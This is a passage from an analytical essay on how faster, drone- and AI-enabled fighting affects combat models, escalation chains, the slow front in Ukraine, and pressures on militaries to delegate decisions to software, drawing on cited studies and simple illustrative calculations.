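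These runs should not be read as forecasts. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021), which presents the model that Ahern and colleagues extended, recommends such models more for exploring ideas than for prediction, and leaves comparison with historical battles for later.

### Striking first with missiles

Lanchester's equations describe steady fire, but missile ships do much of their damage in a few large salvoes. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treats each salvo as a single event:

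ships B loses = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

A and B are now the numbers of ships on each side. Each A ship fires α accurate missiles, each B ship can shoot down b₃ of them, and b₁ hits put one B ship out of action. The same equation with the letters swapped gives A's losses.

Striking first can matter far more when firepower arrives in a single strike than when both sides fire steadily. Hughes gives a simplified example in which three aircraft carriers fight two, and each carrier's aircraft can disable one enemy carrier. If the three strike first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, only one of the three is left to face them. If both sides strike at once, the larger force wins but loses two carriers. Under steady fire, it would lose the equivalent of about three-quarters of one carrier, because the smaller force would weaken before it could do its full damage.

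Deciding quickly is only part of striking first. Hughes concludes that the side that finds its enemy first gets to attack first, and he adds a scouting term that reduces a salvo's power when a force has located its targets poorly. A captain who can order a launch in one second gains nothing while the enemy fleet is still hidden. Hughes gives command no term of its own because it affects so many of the others. He also finds that a surprise attack does less harm to a fleet with more ships, or with ships that can take more hits.

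Hughes reports that Thomas Beall, a US Navy lieutenant, tested the model's equations and the older ones for gunfire on 14 battles from the two world wars. The equations reproduced the results fairly well once Beall put in what had actually happened, including when each side opened fire and how often it hit. Nobody could have known these figures beforehand, so Hughes concludes that the model has no power to predict a battle.

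One of his examples supports Boyd more than the equations do. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German torpedo boats fired a salvo that hit no British battleship, but the British commander turned his line away and the German battleships escaped. A model of hits and losses cannot capture how a well-timed threat changes the enemy's behaviour.

### When speed gains little or does harm

Decoys can turn a first strike into a mistake. Suppose two fleets have three ships each, and every ship carries four missiles, can shoot down two incoming missiles and is disabled by two hits. If the first fleet to fire launches all 12 of its missiles, six get through and disable all three enemy ships. But if decoys draw off half the salvo, only six missiles head for real ships, and the defenders shoot them all down. The first fleet now has no missiles left. The second fleet fires its own 12 and disables all three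 opponents, and the first fleet could not have prevented this by launching sooner.

Scarce ammunition has a similar effect on land. Suppose each unit in the two forces of 100 has eight shots. The fast side fires twice a minute with a 5 per cent chance of a kill per shot, and the slow side fires once a minute with a 10 per cent chance. The fight is even for four minutes, and both sides fall to 67 units. The fast side then runs out of ammunition, while the slow side can fire for another four minutes and reduce its opponent to 40 without further losses. The fast side would have done better to fire more slowly and aim more carefully.

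A defender who loses little by waiting can exploit this by offering cheap targets until the attacker has used up its missiles or revealed its guns, but not when real missiles are seconds away. Station HYPO reports Hughes's finding that warships that put up no defence had a 68 per cent chance of being hit, and that a credible defence lowered that chance. Speed is most valuable when the threat is real and waiting removes the chance to respond, and less valuable when the main uncertainty is whether there is a threat at all.

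Acting first may also achieve little beyond the fight itself. From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) points out that North Korea can attack whenever it wants, without first persuading anyone, and still does not get what it wants from other countries. The comparison is loose because North Korea is also poor and isolated, but it is a fair objection to treating a quick decision as a strategic success.

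Several writers think AI enthusiasts have taken the wrong lesson from Boyd. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) sets out the case that near-instant automated decisions could take armed forces past the limits of human thought. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, objects that thinking about AI in terms of the loop's speed obscures the technology's limitations. Johnson (2022) criticises the automation of command decisions by drawing on the importance Boyd gave to orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see. An essay in War Room (2026) warns that the rush to act first may dismantle the decision model that was supposed to provide the advantage. These objections are strongest in unfamiliar situations. A missile defence system that has to recognise one kind of object has much less to interpret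 than a brigade staff does.

### Using machine speed to buy time

When a machine saves time, a force does not have to use all of it to act sooner. In one of his slides, Boyd recommends compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's. Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to the slides, says Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

In the artillery example, the gun's crew has ten minutes before the battery's shells arrive. Suppose the crew needs four minutes to sort through reports of enemy positions and two minutes to pack up and drive away, which leaves four minutes to choose where to go next. If software cuts the sorting to 30 seconds, the crew can leave three and a half minutes earlier, but that makes it no safer from this battery. Alternatively, the crew can use the time saved to improve a human decision, spending seven and a half minutes choosing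 the next position and still leaving in time.

The same trade-off can decide the Lanchester fight. A side with a two-minute lead and 70 per cent of its rival's effectiveness loses. If it spends one of those minutes having people check the targets, and this raises its effectiveness to 90 per cent, it wins with about 28 units left. If people catch fewer of the machine's errors and effectiveness rises only to 80 per cent, it still loses, because with a one-minute lead it needs 84 per cent to win.

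Deciding faster helps most when software speeds up the finding and sorting that come before a decision, as it might have for the captain of the USS Vincennes. It helps less when an incoming weapon leaves only seconds for the whole process. A rival that also speeds up can cancel out the advantage.

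## How do small automated engagements grow into battles and campaigns?

An engagement changes what both sides know, what munitions they have left and where their weapons are. Any of these changes can start another engagement, as in this invented example from a static front.

A Blue reconnaissance drone is watching a road behind a village when a Red crew in a barn launches an interceptor and destroys it. Blue loses its view of the road, but a second Blue drone has filmed the interceptor climbing out of the barnyard. The launch has exposed a crew that had stayed hidden for days. Four minutes later, two Blue attack drones hit the barn.

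No other crew was protecting that stretch of road from drones, so Red now has a gap in its defences. The survivors call for support. Red's sensors have traced the attack drones' control signal to a row of trees, and a Red howitzer shells the trees. Blue's radar traces the shells to the howitzer, but the drone team in the trees has only one drone left, so Blue's battalion borrows four from the next sector to attack the howitzer. With fewer drones over that sector, a Red infantry squad crosses a field there that it had avoided all week.

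The loss of one drone has led to three more exchanges of fire and probably a fourth in the next sector. Some of these links are more urgent than others. The howitzer may drive away within minutes, but the gap above the road will last until Red finds another crew, which could take hours, and the drone team will be short of drones until a truck arrives.

Armies also start such chains on purpose. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes a Russian example, based on interviews and observation with Ukrainian units. Russian commanders send groups of two to five soldiers towards Ukrainian positions, partly to make Ukrainian drone crews search for them. Russian forces then locate the drone pilots and attack them with artillery, rockets and drones. Once Ukraine has fewer drones watching and the weather is bad, larger groups on motorbikes and buggies try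 to rush through.

### A simple model of chains

A single number, R, can describe how readily fighting spreads, where R is the average number of further engagements each engagement sets off. The values below are illustrations and don't come from any real battle.

Suppose ten engagements start at about the same time. If R is 0.8, they set off eight more, those eight set off about six, and the fighting dies out. The total is

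10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50

If R is 1.2, each round is larger than the last. The ten engagements set off 12, those 12 set off about 14, and the tenth round after the original ten has about 62 (10 × 1.2¹⁰). By then the total is more than 300 engagements.

The shorter each round of fighting is, the less time people have to notice that the fighting is growing. If a round takes an hour, ten rounds take ten hours, and a brigade staff can see the growth and send reserves or call a halt. At five minutes a round, ten rounds take 50 minutes and may be over before the staff has finished its first report.

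Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. Ten initial engagements lead to a total of 100 if R is 0.9 and 200 if R is 0.95. If R is 1 or above, the fighting in the model doesn't end on its own, so something outside the model has to stop it.

Researchers have used similar models for other kinds of violence. Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2020), in *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches*, proposed a randomly branching model of how armed conflict spreads and found it consistent with data on fatalities and geographic extent. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) distinguishes attacks set off by earlier ones from attacks that arise independently. Neither paper covers drone combat, but the distinction matters there too, because a busy battlefield can have many engagements even when few of them set off others.

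### Does speed also raise R?

Speed makes each round come sooner. It can also raise R, because a fast reply catches targets that would have escaped a slow one.

Suppose each engagement exposes two enemy crews. An exposed crew stays for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/20), and if the other side engages every crew it finds in place,

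R = 2 × e^(−t/20)

| Time to reply | R |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.45 |
| 18 minutes | 0.81 |
| 10 minutes | 1.21 |
| 5 minutes | 1.56 |
| 1 minute | 1.90 |

Cutting the reply time from 18 minutes to 10 turns a chain that dies out into one that grows. Cutting it from 5 minutes to 1 adds less, because R cannot exceed 2 when each engagement exposes only two crews. The enemy can also adapt. If crews learn to leave after an average of 10 minutes instead of 20, a 10-minute reply gives an R of only 0.74, and the chain dies out.

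A fast strike may also end a chain of engagements. A crew killed before it can report its attacker's position cannot call for support, and a battery that loses its only gun cannot fire back.

Greater accuracy also has mixed effects. Small attack drones hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they navigate autonomously, up from 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Decoder. More hits leave fewer enemies to shoot back, but they also save ammunition for further attacks. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, AI-aided systems often need one or two drones per target, where crews used to need eight or nine. At two drones per target instead of nine, a team with 36 drones could attack 18 targets instead of four.

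### Many drones or one swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that share tasks and adjust to one another, not just a large number of drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for Russia's mass attacks with long-range drones. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones working together could attack from several directions and repair their own communications network, and would be very different from 10,000 finding targets independently.

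If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random and never miss, they hit between six and seven different targets on average, because some pick the same one. If they divide the targets among themselves, they hit all ten. A swarm can also pass the result of one attack to the next drone without a person relaying it, which shortens the round.

Some weapons already divide targets among themselves in simple ways. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service more than 20 years ago. In a salvo, the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on down the list. Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, using different wing colours to mark each drone's place in a queue. If one misses, the drone behind it takes over the target. A V2U that loses sight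 of the drone ahead may skip forward in the queue and lead its followers to do the same, so this coordination can also spread one drone's mistake to others.

Ukrainian companies have fielded systems that coordinate more of the mission. With one called Pasika, drones fly to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator assigns targets. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had stopped massed assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop, which supports the idea that speed lets fewer targets escape. Another company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with a single operator controlling one scout drone and two bombers. Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

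Ukrainian officials are more cautious about large swarms. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the head of the defence ministry's AI centre says swarms are still in testing. Swarmer's chief executive says people should keep deciding which targets matter. Jaroslaw Ajniuk, who runs a company that makes individual drones more autonomous, calls swarms "completely overrated", though he has a commercial reason to prefer his own approach.

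### The case for autonomous formations

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general who commanded forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan predict in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that drones will fight in much larger formations, the size of a platoon or even a battalion. These formations would combine air, ground and sea machines that share information and coordinate without human intervention. They conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

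Petraeus and Flanagan base part of their case on jamming. Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or deceive the control link within minutes, so onboard software has to finish the mission. They expect the next step to be "autonomy from launch", in which a formation adapts its own actions from the start, within limits a commander has set. People could still redirect the formation or call it off while communications lasted.

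A formation that already has its instructions can also attack faster. In an ordinary attack, staff officers prepare options, a commander chooses one, subordinates pass on the orders, and pilots carry them out. The formation skips most of these steps, so it can exploit an opening before the enemy closes it. In the model, skipping them shortens the round and probably raises R.

Petraeus and Flanagan would keep commanders but have them do more of their work before the fight, by specifying targets, boundaries, time limits, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. A commander might let a formation attack armoured vehicles moving in one corridor but require a person to confirm any attack within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would still decide questions of escalation and political purpose. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge that two automated forces could still escalate within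 minutes to a level that no commander had authorised.

Jamming is a stronger argument than speed for removing human approval, because a drone that has lost its link cannot wait for a person to approve an attack. The argument from speed depends on how much of each engagement is spent waiting for approval. Suppose an attack drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a target 15 km away, and an operator takes a minute to approve the attack. The flight takes twelve and a half minutes, so removing the approval cuts the total from thirteen and a half minutes to twelve and a half. If the drone is already circling 500 metres from the target, the flight takes 25 seconds, and the approval accounts for most of the delay.

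In Petraeus and Flanagan's main combat example, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in December 2024 using only unmanned vehicles and drones. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and coordinated the machines by hand, so this was not an autonomous formation. Careful planning kept the brigade from losing any machines to jamming, and infantry later advanced to take the ground. The attack shows that machines can take over the most dangerous part of an assault, but not that human control slowed it down. Petraeus and Flanagan count drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones, so their prediction about whole autonomous formations goes well beyond current experience.

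*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) disputes the wider expectation that machines will replace masses of people in war, attributing it more to Western cultural bias than to the demands of modern warfare. The argument draws on history and political theory, so it cannot settle what a new kind of formation would do, but it raises the question of who would hold the ground afterwards.

### What stops a chain

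The basic model has no shortage of targets or drones, so a chain with R above 1 grows forever. In a version with limited targets, only 100 more are within reach after the first ten engagements, and R falls in proportion to the number left. If R starts at 1.2, the fighting peaks at about 13 engagements in the second round, and the chain ends after about 68 in all. With five-minute rounds, it is nearly over in 50 minutes. A shortage of drones would have the same effect.

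After a 50-minute fight, the two sides have to restock. If that takes two days, one cycle of fighting and resupply lasts just under 49 hours. Machines that fought ten times as fast would finish the fight in 5 minutes but shorten the cycle by less than 2 per cent.

Batteries limit how far a chain of engagements can spread. A small drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 20 minutes can reach 24 km on a one-way mission, and less with a heavy warhead or a strong headwind. To attack targets farther away, its crew must move forward, use a relay or hand them to a larger and scarcer weapon.

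Jamming can break a chain at any point. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that most unmanned systems become useless when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the link to their operator. Autonomy helps when the link is lost, but much less in fog and rain, which can blind an autonomous drone's cameras as well as a piloted one's.

Transport is the hardest limit to remove, because attackers use up supplies quickly and the defender can hit the vehicles bringing more. Watling finds that advancing forces outrun their supplies and lose momentum, which gives the defender time to rebuild. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* argues that autonomous systems would deny an enemy the natural lulls in which it recovers. They could prevent lulls caused by tired operators, but attacks would still pause when ammunition ran out.

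Forces also have to hold ground. Analysts cited in Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets* say that drones complement infantry, artillery and armour, particularly for this task. But Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced the first capture of an enemy position without infantry, and said ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. Unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous, however, and taking one position is easier than holding a district.

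### Fast engagements and a slow front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether fast engagements speed up a campaign. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French study in which drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. By September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes above 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

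Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces made more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, or about 68,000 a month. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) gives the ministry's later monthly totals. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, is the usual source for movement of the front, as in *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports the institute's figures through October.

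| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful Ukrainian drone strikes per month | About 68,000 | 105,800 in January, 200,218 in June | Gamereactor, Hodunova |
| Russian net gain per day | 13.2 sq km | About 0.4 sq km, January to October | Institute for the Study of War, Hindustan Times |

Ukraine's monthly strikes roughly tripled while Russia's advance almost stopped. Even in 2025, Russia advanced slowly for a year of heavy fighting. The territory it gained that year, spread evenly along the 1,200 km front, would make a strip 4 km deep.

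One weakness of the strike totals is that they come from one side, whose drone units earn points towards new equipment for each verified strike. The totals also cannot show how much chaining took place. June's total, about 6,700 strikes a day, could mean 6,700 separate attacks with an R of zero, or 670 independent attacks that set off the rest with an R of 0.9.

Net gains also leave out ground that changes hands in both directions. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* puts Russia's net gain for November 2026 at just under 20 square kilometres. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, using the institute's more detailed count, reports that Russian forces took or consolidated about 197 square kilometres that month, while Ukrainian forces retook or cleared about 214, apparently including areas that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated. Even 197 square kilometres, spread along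 the whole front, is a strip only about 160 metres deep.

Fast drone engagements help explain why the campaign moves slowly. Drones make movement dangerous within 15 to 25 km of the front, by the institute's estimate, and neither army can gather large forces within 30 km. Russian attackers therefore often advance in groups of one to three. A strike that takes minutes can force a battalion to spend days moving a few soldiers at a time. Re: Russia also attributes the stalemate to drones' control of the lower airspace, which prevents either side from concentrating or supplying large formations unseen.

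Successful operations have depended on slow preparation. The commanders Watling interviewed divide the seizure of one contested sector into about seven phases over five to ten days. They watch the area behind the sector, cut off supplies, wear down the defenders and only then clear the ground. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk, mainly by disrupting its supply routes, and the city's fall did not open the way to a larger advance.

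Small attacks have still affected whole campaigns. From late 2025, Ukrainian forces struck more Russian radars and air-defence launchers, which opened gaps for drones to reach supply roads farther back. In early 2026, Ukrainian counterattacks in the south probably led Russia to move elite units there from the Pokrovsk area. Hindustan Times describes a longer operation around Lyman, in which Ukraine prepared over the summer, used drones to weaken Russian supply lines, and attacked with infantry and armour in September. The Ukrainian corps commander said his forces had retaken 107 square miles (277 sq km) by mid-October, and the operation ended Russia's plan to surround the remaining cities of the Donetsk region.

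A gap in air defences or a disrupted supply line led to the next operation, much as in the village example, but the steps took weeks or months and staffs planned many of them. Drones were only part of the cause. The institute also credits better Ukrainian planning and Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network.

### Would more autonomy move the front?

The war in Ukraine has tested fast weapons much more thoroughly than autonomous ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, with people still central to decisions about attacks. However, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an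 unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. *Defining Autonomy* sets a higher standard, under which a machine is given a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. It finds that nobody has fielded such a system. The slow-moving front therefore cannot refute Petraeus and Flanagan's prediction, because the formations it concerns barely exist.

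More autonomy would probably make the area near the front deadlier. One operator could direct more drones, jamming would stop fewer of them, and fewer targets would escape. If both armies gained equally, the zone in which neither can move would probably widen, and campaigns would become even slower. Ukraine's Hornet drones already extend the danger to supply roads. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons expert who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards an area more than 100 miles (160 km) away, where AI directs them onto military targets.

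If Ukraine can suppress Russian drones while its own keep flying, its vehicles could move again, as they did around Lyman. The Institute for the Study of War expects this kind of advantage to last only until Russia adapts. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) raises the question of whether either army can turn drone dominance into sustained advances, since many attacks advance 10 km and then stall as reserves arrive.

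Autonomous transport may do more for such an advance than faster attack drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. If machines could carry enough ammunition, fuel and water through the zone, an attack could continue after its first supplies ran out. But a few more drone loads would not sustain an armoured brigade, because tanks burn tonnes of fuel.

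## Why would faster fighting hand machines decisions at higher levels?

Faster fighting could lead a force to give software higher-level decisions in four ways. Human approvals could become the slowest step. Overloaded officers could stop judging what they approve. Software could take over the coordinating work of intermediate headquarters. Governments could delegate to software because they fear a rival will do so first. In Ukraine, drones have made engagements faster while the front has barely moved. Commanders there may still come under pressure to delegate, because a headquarters can hold up the units below it even in a slow campaign.

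### When approval is the slowest step

Suppose a kill chain takes 60 minutes, including 10 minutes of human approval. Approval accounts for 17 per cent of the total, and few commanders would bother to remove it. If machines cut the other 50 minutes to one, the chain takes 11 minutes and approval accounts for 91 per cent of it, even though the officer is no slower than before.

Removing approval saves the same ten minutes in both chains. That delay matters only if the target might leave, so the percentages alone aren't enough to judge its importance. The exposed crews in the earlier model stay for 20 minutes on average. Removing approval raises the chance of finding such a crew still there from 5 to 8 per cent in the slow chain and from 58 to 95 per cent in the fast one. It gains nothing against a bridge in either chain, because a bridge stays where it is.

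Much of this gain is possible without delegating the decision to a machine. If the officer in the fast chain approves in two minutes instead of ten, the chance is 86 per cent. Removing the officer adds only nine percentage points.

The number of requests can be a bigger problem than the time each one takes. An officer who needs two minutes per request can answer 30 an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, 120 will be waiting after four hours. A request that arrives then will wait four hours, by which time most mobile targets will have gone. Three officers sharing the work could keep the average wait below a minute, but they would have to avoid approving two strikes on the same truck or promising the same drones twice. Coordinating this way is manageable for three people but much harder for 30.

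NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, describes "information-to-decision latency", the delay between receiving information and making a decision, as the greatest vulnerability when threats evolve in seconds. It blames manual processes and separate data systems, so much of the delay may come before anyone is asked to approve anything.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes a stronger claim, that a cycle can never run faster than the person at its "decide" step. It applies this only to certain contests in which speed is decisive, starting with cyber attacks. According to a tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. Even so, an hour of human review of a repair would take up only about 4 per cent of that day. Review would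 become the main obstacle only if the average falls to an hour, and then to a minute by 2028, as the tracker projects.

At higher levels of command, the decision usually makes up a smaller share of the total delay. If a brigade needs 30 minutes to decide where to send its reserve drones, and the drones take 30 minutes to get there, the decision is half the delay. If a corps needs eight hours to decide on an attack and its brigades need two days to move into position, the decision is 14 per cent of the delay. A corps commander in a hurry would do better to start the brigades moving while the staff finishes the plan.

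Fast fighting can still create more work for higher headquarters. A battalion that stops approving individual strikes may use up its drones in an hour instead of a day. The brigade then gets up to 24 requests a day for more drones instead of one, and may want software to answer them.

### How overloaded officers could give up control

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that officers will surrender control to machines without anyone ordering them to. In the second of three essays, they criticise the American policy of "humans with AI", under which machines advise and people make the important decisions (Hill and Gerras, 2024). The policy assumes that people and machines perform better together than either does alone. Hill and Gerras think the policy will fail in high-intensity war even if people have better judgement than machines, because the fighting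 will move too fast for them to use it.

Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors, large numbers of autonomous weapons and closely networked operations together produce more decisions, make each one harder and leave less time for it. Officers cannot get more time, and each late decision makes the next one more out of date. They can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when every headquarters is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise.

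An officer with 120 requests waiting could approve them in groups of ten. At two minutes a group, that would take 24 minutes, or 12 seconds per target. The officer could also accept each of the software's recommendations after a glance, or change the settings without permission to lower the priority of some decisions, extend deadlines, hide details or let the software approve more by itself. If the software cleared two-thirds of the 60 requests that arrive each hour, only 20 would reach the officer, who can handle 30.

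All of these clear the backlog and leave a person formally in charge, so superiors may not notice that anything is wrong. Hill and Gerras compare the officer to the heroine of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When she falls behind, she stuffs them into her hat and blouse. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

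The shortcuts can also cause trouble elsewhere. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread through complex, tightly connected systems. An officer who extends a deadline to ease one queue might, for example, delay an artillery strike until friendly troops have reached the target.

Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces should develop "empowered military AI", designed to make lethal decisions itself. If officers will defer to a machine anyway, one built to weigh the risk to human life might make more humane decisions than one built only to advise. This is a reasonable point about design, but it assumes that engineers can specify those risks well enough and that the armed forces can test the result.

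The series also questions how much judgement a force would lose. Its first essay, War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition needs a predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. War rarely offers these conditions. But missing feedback also makes it hard to train and test a machine. Hill and Gerras reply that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, but it can learn only if someone finds out that they were mistakes.

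The weakest part of the argument is the claim that officers have no way to slow down. That is true of a crew facing incoming missiles, but a headquarters choosing targets for an attack can answer the 30 most important requests each hour and let the others lapse. It loses some opportunities this way but keeps control of the decisions, which some commanders may prefer.

Hill and Gerras also have little direct evidence. Their main military example is a user of Israel's Lavender targeting system who reported spending 20 seconds on each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the standard was lowered openly by commanders rather than secretly by overloaded officers.

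### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. Experiments on whether people follow wrong recommendations have produced very different results, apparently because some participants could check the advice and others could not.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images, each labelled as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its label, and they had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from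 72 to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Those who reversed had been less confident in their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft from the shape of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, and the public took the test three years earlier.

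Kahn and colleagues' estimate of how often people rejected correct advice is probably much too high. They report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that distrust is a bigger problem than deference. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Their total of 516 cadet trials is about the same as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include trials in which cadets were right from the start and had nothing to change.

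The cadets could compare an aircraft with a picture, but Holbrook's participants could not look at the marks again. An officer who spends 12 seconds on each target in a bundle is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Better software may not help, because people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, according to a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite. A reviewer who sees one bad recommendation in fifty gets little practice at spotting bad ones.

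Military users may be more sceptical about moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop* is a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions. No participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But people don't always notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine.

None of these experiments tests overload directly, because participants took one case at a time, with no queue. The results make it plausible that officers will defer when they cannot check, but they don't establish Hill and Gerras's prediction that officers will defer more as the backlog grows.

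Human checking also has limits. According to The Cipher Brief, a reviewer who repeats all of the machine's work gives up much of the time the machine saved, while one who checks nothing adds little. Reviewers are more useful when they look for errors that people catch easily and the machine tends to miss. For instance, a reviewer might skip the software's measurement of a truck's length and look for children standing next to the truck.

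### Could software replace intermediate headquarters?

Armies have layers of headquarters partly because one person can direct only a few others, a limit known as the span of control. A commander with five subordinate units has ten pairs of units that might get in each other's way, while a commander with 50 has 1,225.

Software that keeps track of those pairs could remove whole layers of command. If each commander directs four subordinates, a force of 4,096 drones and vehicles needs six layers and 1,365 commanders. If software lets each commander direct 64, two layers and 65 commanders are enough. If each layer takes five minutes to pass on an order, the order reaches the machines in 10 minutes instead of 30.

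This mechanism could work even in a slow war, since a force might remove headquarters to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a US corps that used targeting software and 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Faster fighting gives a force another reason to remove headquarters.

But intermediate headquarters also set priorities between units. Suppose two battalions ask for the brigade's last 40 drones, one to hold a bridge and the other to hold a village. Software may predict quite well how many attackers each battalion could stop, but it cannot determine from those numbers whether the bridge matters more than the village unless a person has already decided how much each is worth.

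Brookings (2020) makes this distinction in economic terms. Prediction fills in missing information, judgement determines which outcomes are worth having, and machine learning makes only prediction cheaper. Brookings therefore questions the common claim that replacing people with AI will speed up combat, and expects people to become more important as reliance on AI grows. A CSIS essay reaches a similar conclusion about people "across the entire chain of command", but adds that a machine's prediction and a person's judgement will become harder to tell apart.

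A study abstract quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) predicts that forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, because they have to deal with problems of data and judgement. An army that cuts 1,300 commanders might need hundreds of people to label images, test updates and investigate errors, such as the software sending 64 vehicles to the wrong village.

A flat force is also fragile. If jamming cuts off one commander in the two-layer force, 64 machines lose human direction at once. In the six-layer force, the same failure affects four units, and another commander is often nearby. Software seems most likely to take over routine allocation within a battle, where someone has already set the priorities and the communication links work.

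### Fear of a faster rival

A government that would prefer to keep people in charge might still delegate decisions to machines because it expects its rival to delegate. In a simple game that illustrates this problem, each side chooses whether people or machines decide. The numbers rank the results for each side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Blue's rank listed first.

| | Red keeps people deciding | Red delegates |
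|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Blue delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red keeps people in charge, Blue gets 4 by delegating to machines and 3 by keeping people in charge too. If Red delegates, Blue gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping people in charge. Red faces the same choice, so each side does better by delegating whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides delegate and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept people in charge.

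As US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall described the situation in the top right corner of the table: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024) quote him in the last of their essays and write that "simple game theory" suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop machines that decide for themselves. They don't set out the game, and its result depends on the numbers used.

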